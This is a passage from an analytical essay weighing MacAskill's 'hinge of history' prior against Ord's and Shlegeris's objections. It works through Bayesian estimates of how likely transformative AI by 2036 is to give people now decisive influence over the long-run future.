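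Lewis thought a reader of the chapter would never guess that these facts were such strong evidence, because MacAskill also lists several weaknesses in them. He was also suspicious that MacAskill's possible priors differ by a factor of ten billion while his final range covers only a factor of ten. If we don't know whether to start with a prior of 1 in 100 million or 1 in a million trillion, the final answer should normally be just as uncertain. This is good reason to think that MacAskill's 0.1% to 1% is mostly a direct judgement about our time rather than a result of updating from the astronomical prior.

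Someone who can't choose between the rows of the table might average the priors. Suppose they give a weight of 10% to Ord's 1 in 20 and 90% to 1 in 100,000. The average is about 0.5%, and a likelihood ratio of 100 raises it to about 33%. Ord argued against MacAskill that giving even modest weight to a declining prior prevents H from starting out extremely improbable.

But the past is also evidence about which prior to trust. If we divide history into 20 periods with equal numbers of lives, Laplace's rule gave only a 1 in 21 chance that none of them would contain a pivotal event. A model in which such events are very rare would have given that outcome a probability close to 1. The weight on Ord's prior therefore falls from 10% to about 0.5%, the average falls to about 0.03%, and a ratio of 100 raises it only to about 2.7%. When a commenter suggested a correction of this kind, Ord agreed that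 it would reduce or remove the effect he had described.

The bottom right cell of the table is also hard to justify because of double counting. A ratio as high as 10,000 almost certainly depends on the fact that we live early in history. Ord's prior of 1 in 20 already reflects that fact, so applying the ratio to his prior counts it twice.

### Shlegeris's reply and the improbability of being early

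In 2020 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued that MacAskill's starting probability was the main flaw in his case. He first objected to the original essay's assumption that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. If every century is equally dangerous, this assumption implies an extinction risk of only about one in a billion per century. If the risk varies, at most about 9,200 of the 10 billion centuries can have a risk as high as 0.1%. So anyone who puts this century's risk at 0.1% is already assuming that at most about one century in a million is as dangerous.

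MacAskill replied that he had stated the prior badly. He restated it as 1/*n* for a civilisation that lasts *n* centuries, which implies nothing about how long civilisation will last. Shlegeris accepted that this correction removed the problem.

His other main objection still holds despite this. We already seem to live extraordinarily early in a potentially vast future, and he thought this earliness accounts for most of what is surprising about H. Once we know we are early, it isn't very surprising that we are influential too.

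A commenter showed how this works with a future of 10^100 people. Call the 10 billion most influential of them "influential" and the first 100 billion "early". A random person has a 1 in 10^90 chance of being influential and a 1 in 10^89 chance of being early. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(influential given early) = P(early given influential) × 10^-90 ÷ 10^-89 = P(early given influential) ÷ 10

The size of the future cancels out. If a fifth of the most influential people are early, then an early person has a 2% chance of being one of them. Raising that chance to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 5.4, instead of the 11 million needed from a prior of 1 in 100 million. By coincidence, 5.4 is also the estimate above for how strongly the evidence of 2025 and 2026 supports T. But that evidence supports H less strongly than it supports T, because T can be true when H is false.

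MacAskill called the calculation "exactly right" and found it striking that our earliness supports H far more than the familiar arguments about when AI will arrive and what will follow. Another commenter thought this gave earliness too much credit. By the same reasoning, being human and not a neutrino supports H more than 10^70 times as much as any argument about AI, because neutrinos vastly outnumber humans. We don't need to consider neutrinos when assessing AI, because we already know that we aren't neutrinos. Unless we are in a simulation, we know just as well that billions of people, not trillions of trillions, have lived before us, so the sensible starting point for H is its probability given those facts.

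MacAskill still doubted that being early was enough to justify spending now. If it were, he argued, hunter-gatherers and medieval farmers should have been able to do even more good than we can. He asked readers whether they would rather give a bag of oats to an altruist in one of those periods or sell it today and use the money. A commenter calculated that a 50 kg bag would sell for about £6 today and would have been a far larger share of someone's wealth in the Middle Ages. That weakens the example, but MacAskill is right that being early isn't sufficient for influence. The 2% depends directly on the share of the most influential people who are early, which remains a guess.

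Shlegeris also argued that the low prior counts against saving. If money can grow exponentially for centuries, someone who saves this early could eventually have enormous influence, and the prior makes such a special position improbable. MacAskill replied that to justify saving today, you need only think that this year probably isn't the best one for giving. If you have 70 years in which to give and one of them offers by far the best opportunity, you should save in the other 69.

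This reply works only if the donor can recognise the best year when it comes. A commenter pointed out that someone who won't trust their judgement that an opportunity is exceptional today will have the same difficulty in year 19. Shlegeris suggested a plan that avoids much of this difficulty. He thought the year people first build superintelligence would probably offer more influence than 2020, so people should use the time before it to train researchers who could do good work then. They would need to foresee one event a few decades ahead, rather than recognise an opportunity that nobody has yet imagined, as someone running a general fund for the distant future would.

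### MacAskill's revision in 2025

MacAskill's view of AI moved in both directions after his essay. *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020) lists among its topics why AI stood out to him a bit less than before as a pivotal technology. In the interview, he separated the Bostrom and Yudkowsky story's claim that most of the future gets decided in a brief period from its claim that the period is now. He thought the two together were extraordinary enough to need very strong arguments.

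By 2025 he was working almost entirely on how to prepare for advanced AI. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been comparing two ways of reasoning since he wrote the essay. Taking the "outside view" means assuming that we could be living at any time and that long-run trends will continue. Taking the "inside view" means trying to understand the mechanisms behind a trend, which sometimes gives reason to expect the trend to break. In early 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential growth of coronavirus cases seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change.

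He thought inside-view reasoners had been right about the pandemic, the timing of vaccines, the growth of solar power, and progress in AI. Some of them had also bet money on their views and earned far more than the market. He admitted that his comparison was informal and wished he had kept a proper record.

Failures that MacAskill didn't notice or remember could outweigh the four successes he cites. Suppose good inside-view reasoners get 80% of such calls right and poor ones get 40%. Four successes out of four then favour the view that they are good by a ratio of 16. If there were also six failures, the ratio would be about 0.02, strong evidence that they are poor. The four successes also probably aren't independent, since MacAskill says they came from a particular group within one community.

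The other reason he changed his view was better evidence about AI itself. AI systems now did fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, and researchers had documented fast growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. He therefore thought AI that could automate AI research was in sight. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, didn't share many of his views.

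The interview describes him as "wrong(ish)" about timelines and the hinge, but he didn't give a new probability for H. All four of his successes concern how fast something would change. None is evidence about whether a change will be permanent or whether a donor can steer it, so they give him a reason to raise T but little reason to raise D or L. They could still affect H a lot, because they reduce his confidence in the kind of reasoning that made H look so improbable.

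### Working forwards from a forecast

The other way to estimate H starts from the future we expect. For illustration, give transformative AI by 2036 (T) a probability of 50%, D 20% if T is true, and L 50% if both are true:

P(T and D and L) = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%

The 50% chance of T is higher than the 22% to 32% that came from combining Davidson's priors with recent measurements. Using that range instead gives a product of 2.2% to 3.2%. The 20% for D is the chance that AI's arrival settles nearly everything, and the 50% for L reflects doubt about whether anyone knows how to improve the outcome.

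People with different AI timelines should usually choose different values for all three numbers. Someone with short timelines expects very fast progress, which makes a decisive lead more plausible but leaves less time to negotiate treaties or train researchers. If AI does arrive by 2036, someone with long timelines thinks it will probably come near the end of the period, when people have had more time to prepare.

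| | T | D given T | L given T and D | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Short timelines | 90% | 30% | 30% | 8% |
| Long timelines | 10% | 15% | 60% | 0.9% |

In this example the changes to D and L cancel out, so H differs ninefold, just as T does. The long-timelines row is too low because it leaves out AI that arrives after 2036. Suppose this forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival between 2036 and 2075, keeps D at 15%, and sets L at 10% because people in the 2050s could probably do more than people today. That adds 0.9 percentage points, which doubles the total.

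The same percentage change in any of the three inputs has the same effect on the product, so the most important input is the one that reasonable people disagree about most. With the other inputs at their central values, raising either T or L from 10% to 90% raises the product from 1% to 9%. But informed people could defend any value of D from 2% to 80%, which would move the product from 0.5% to 20%.

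D therefore matters most, although forecasters have spent far more effort on T. Even certainty that T is true would only raise the central estimate from 5% to 10%. We will know by 2036 whether T was true, but people might still disagree about D a century later.

A group of forecasters should average its members' products rather than multiply their average inputs. Suppose half the group gives 90% to T and 38% to D, and the other half gives 10% to T and 2% to D. The averages are 50% and 20%, so with L at 50% the product is 5%. Averaging the members' own products gives 8.6%, because the people who expect AI soon also tend to expect it to settle more. A survey with only separate questions about each claim would miss this.

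### A low estimate of H and a high estimate of T

Suppose someone accepts a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and keeps H at 0.1%, the bottom of MacAskill's range. H can't be less probable than the combination of T, D and L, so:

P(D and L given T) ≤ 0.1% ÷ 50% = 0.2%

If they also assign L a 50% chance given D, their probability for D can be at most 0.4%, a fiftieth of the central value above. They must then be almost certain that transformative AI will not settle the long-run future, or that nobody alive now can do much about how it turns out.

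The position looks odder as T rises. When T was at 10%, the same person could give D and L together as much as 1%. To keep H at 0.1% when T reaches 50%, they have to keep the combined figure below 0.2%. If they began at the limit, the news that AI is closer must also have convinced them that AI is only a fifth as likely to give us a hinge. There could be reasons for that, such as evidence that AI spreads too evenly for anyone to gain a decisive lead. But they would have to base the lower figure on such evidence, not on a wish to keep H where it was.

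MacAskill uses this connection to argue against the Bostrom and Yudkowsky story, at least the version in which people now can influence the outcome. The inference is valid, but it works equally well in reverse, since anyone who gives that version a 5% chance must give H at least 5%. Someone whose estimates conflict should revise the one with less support.

A commenter on Shlegeris's reply raised another problem with arguing from one strange implication. A theory as broad as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's has many implications, and a critic can choose the one that looks most improbable. If a true theory has 20 independent implications, each with a 5% chance of looking absurd in advance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. MacAskill could answer that our influence is the implication that matters most for what we should do. Its importance explains why he examined it but gives no reason to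 judge the theory's truth by that implication's strangeness.

Ord thought that MacAskill's prior "proves too much", because it gives almost no probability to extinction or lock-in soon. The prior was low because he assumed a small chance of an enormously long future. But that assumption is also compatible with a 50% chance of extinction in the next hundred years, so it can't be a good reason to dismiss the danger.

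MacAskill's correction partly answers this. His revised prior is compatible with a high risk of extinction, because if the world ends soon, we won't be among the most influential people in a vast future. It is also compatible with a lock-in that nobody alive now can affect. In reply to Shlegeris, he listed other ways the prior could be right. For example, extinction might be more likely now than later but harder to prevent, or later people might find another way to affect just as much value. He also lowered his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war this century to below 0.1%.

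The revised prior still counts heavily against the possibility that we face a serious danger now, can reduce it, and will have a vast future if we do. Lewis thought it strange that anyone could reach this conclusion just by counting future people. Before scientists had modelled the climate after a nuclear war, someone could have used the same argument to rule out nuclear winter as a serious threat to humanity's survival. But whether soot would block the sun depends on physics, not on how many people might one day live in other galaxies.

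Ord's objection therefore seems right in this narrower form. The astronomical prior mostly reflects how unlikely a random member of a vast civilisation is to live as early as we do. We already know we live early, so this prior shouldn't make us reject a claim about what AI can do. MacAskill's warning about bad reasoning is harder to dismiss. The 20% for D and the 50% for L come from informal arguments by a small group of people, and most of those arguments could be wrong in the same way.

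We can combine the methods by giving each some weight. Shlegeris asked MacAskill how much of his 0.1% came from the possibility that his sceptical model was wrong. If that model gives H almost no chance, nearly all of the probability of H must come from the alternatives. Giving the sceptical model a weight of 80% and the forward estimate of 5% a weight of 20% produces a probability of about 1%. MacAskill's published range of 0.1% to 1% corresponds to giving the forward estimate a weight of 2% to 20%. If his experience since 2019 has raised that weight to half, his probability for H should now be about 2.5%, though he hasn't said this.

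Even an estimate at the bottom of MacAskill's range wouldn't make work on AI pointless. He wrote in 2019 that altruists should plausibly put significant resources into what would be best if we live at a hinge, whether the chance of that is 30% or 0.1%. A higher probability mainly affects how they should divide resources between spending now and saving or building a movement.

### Counting the AI evidence once

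Combining the two methods can count the same evidence twice. The forward estimate of 5% uses a forecast of 50% for T, which already relied on recent progress in AI. Using the 5% as a prior and applying a likelihood ratio of 10 for that progress would wrongly raise the estimate to about 34%.

To work out how much the AI evidence had already contributed, we can set T to Davidson's prior for AGI by 2036, which was 8%. With the same values for D and L, the product is 0.8%. Raising T to 50% increases the product to 5%, which multiplies the odds of H by about 6.5. This is the whole effect of the AI evidence through T, so a further update for benchmark scores, investment or METR's time horizons would count that evidence twice.

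One piece of evidence can properly affect more than one input. METR's estimate that Anthropic's research has roughly doubled in pace makes early arrival more likely, and it may also make a decisive lead more likely. But D is a probability given T, so the estimate should raise D only to the extent that it makes lock-in more likely when we already assume that transformative AI arrives by 2036.

New evidence about D alone can go directly into the forward estimate. Suppose a long experiment finds that copies of an AI system keep their goals far more reliably than expected, and suppose this result is three times as likely if D is true as if D is false. The probability of D then rises from 20% to about 43%, and the probability of H rises from 5% to about 11%. Certainty that transformative AI will arrive by 2036 would raise the probability of H by less.
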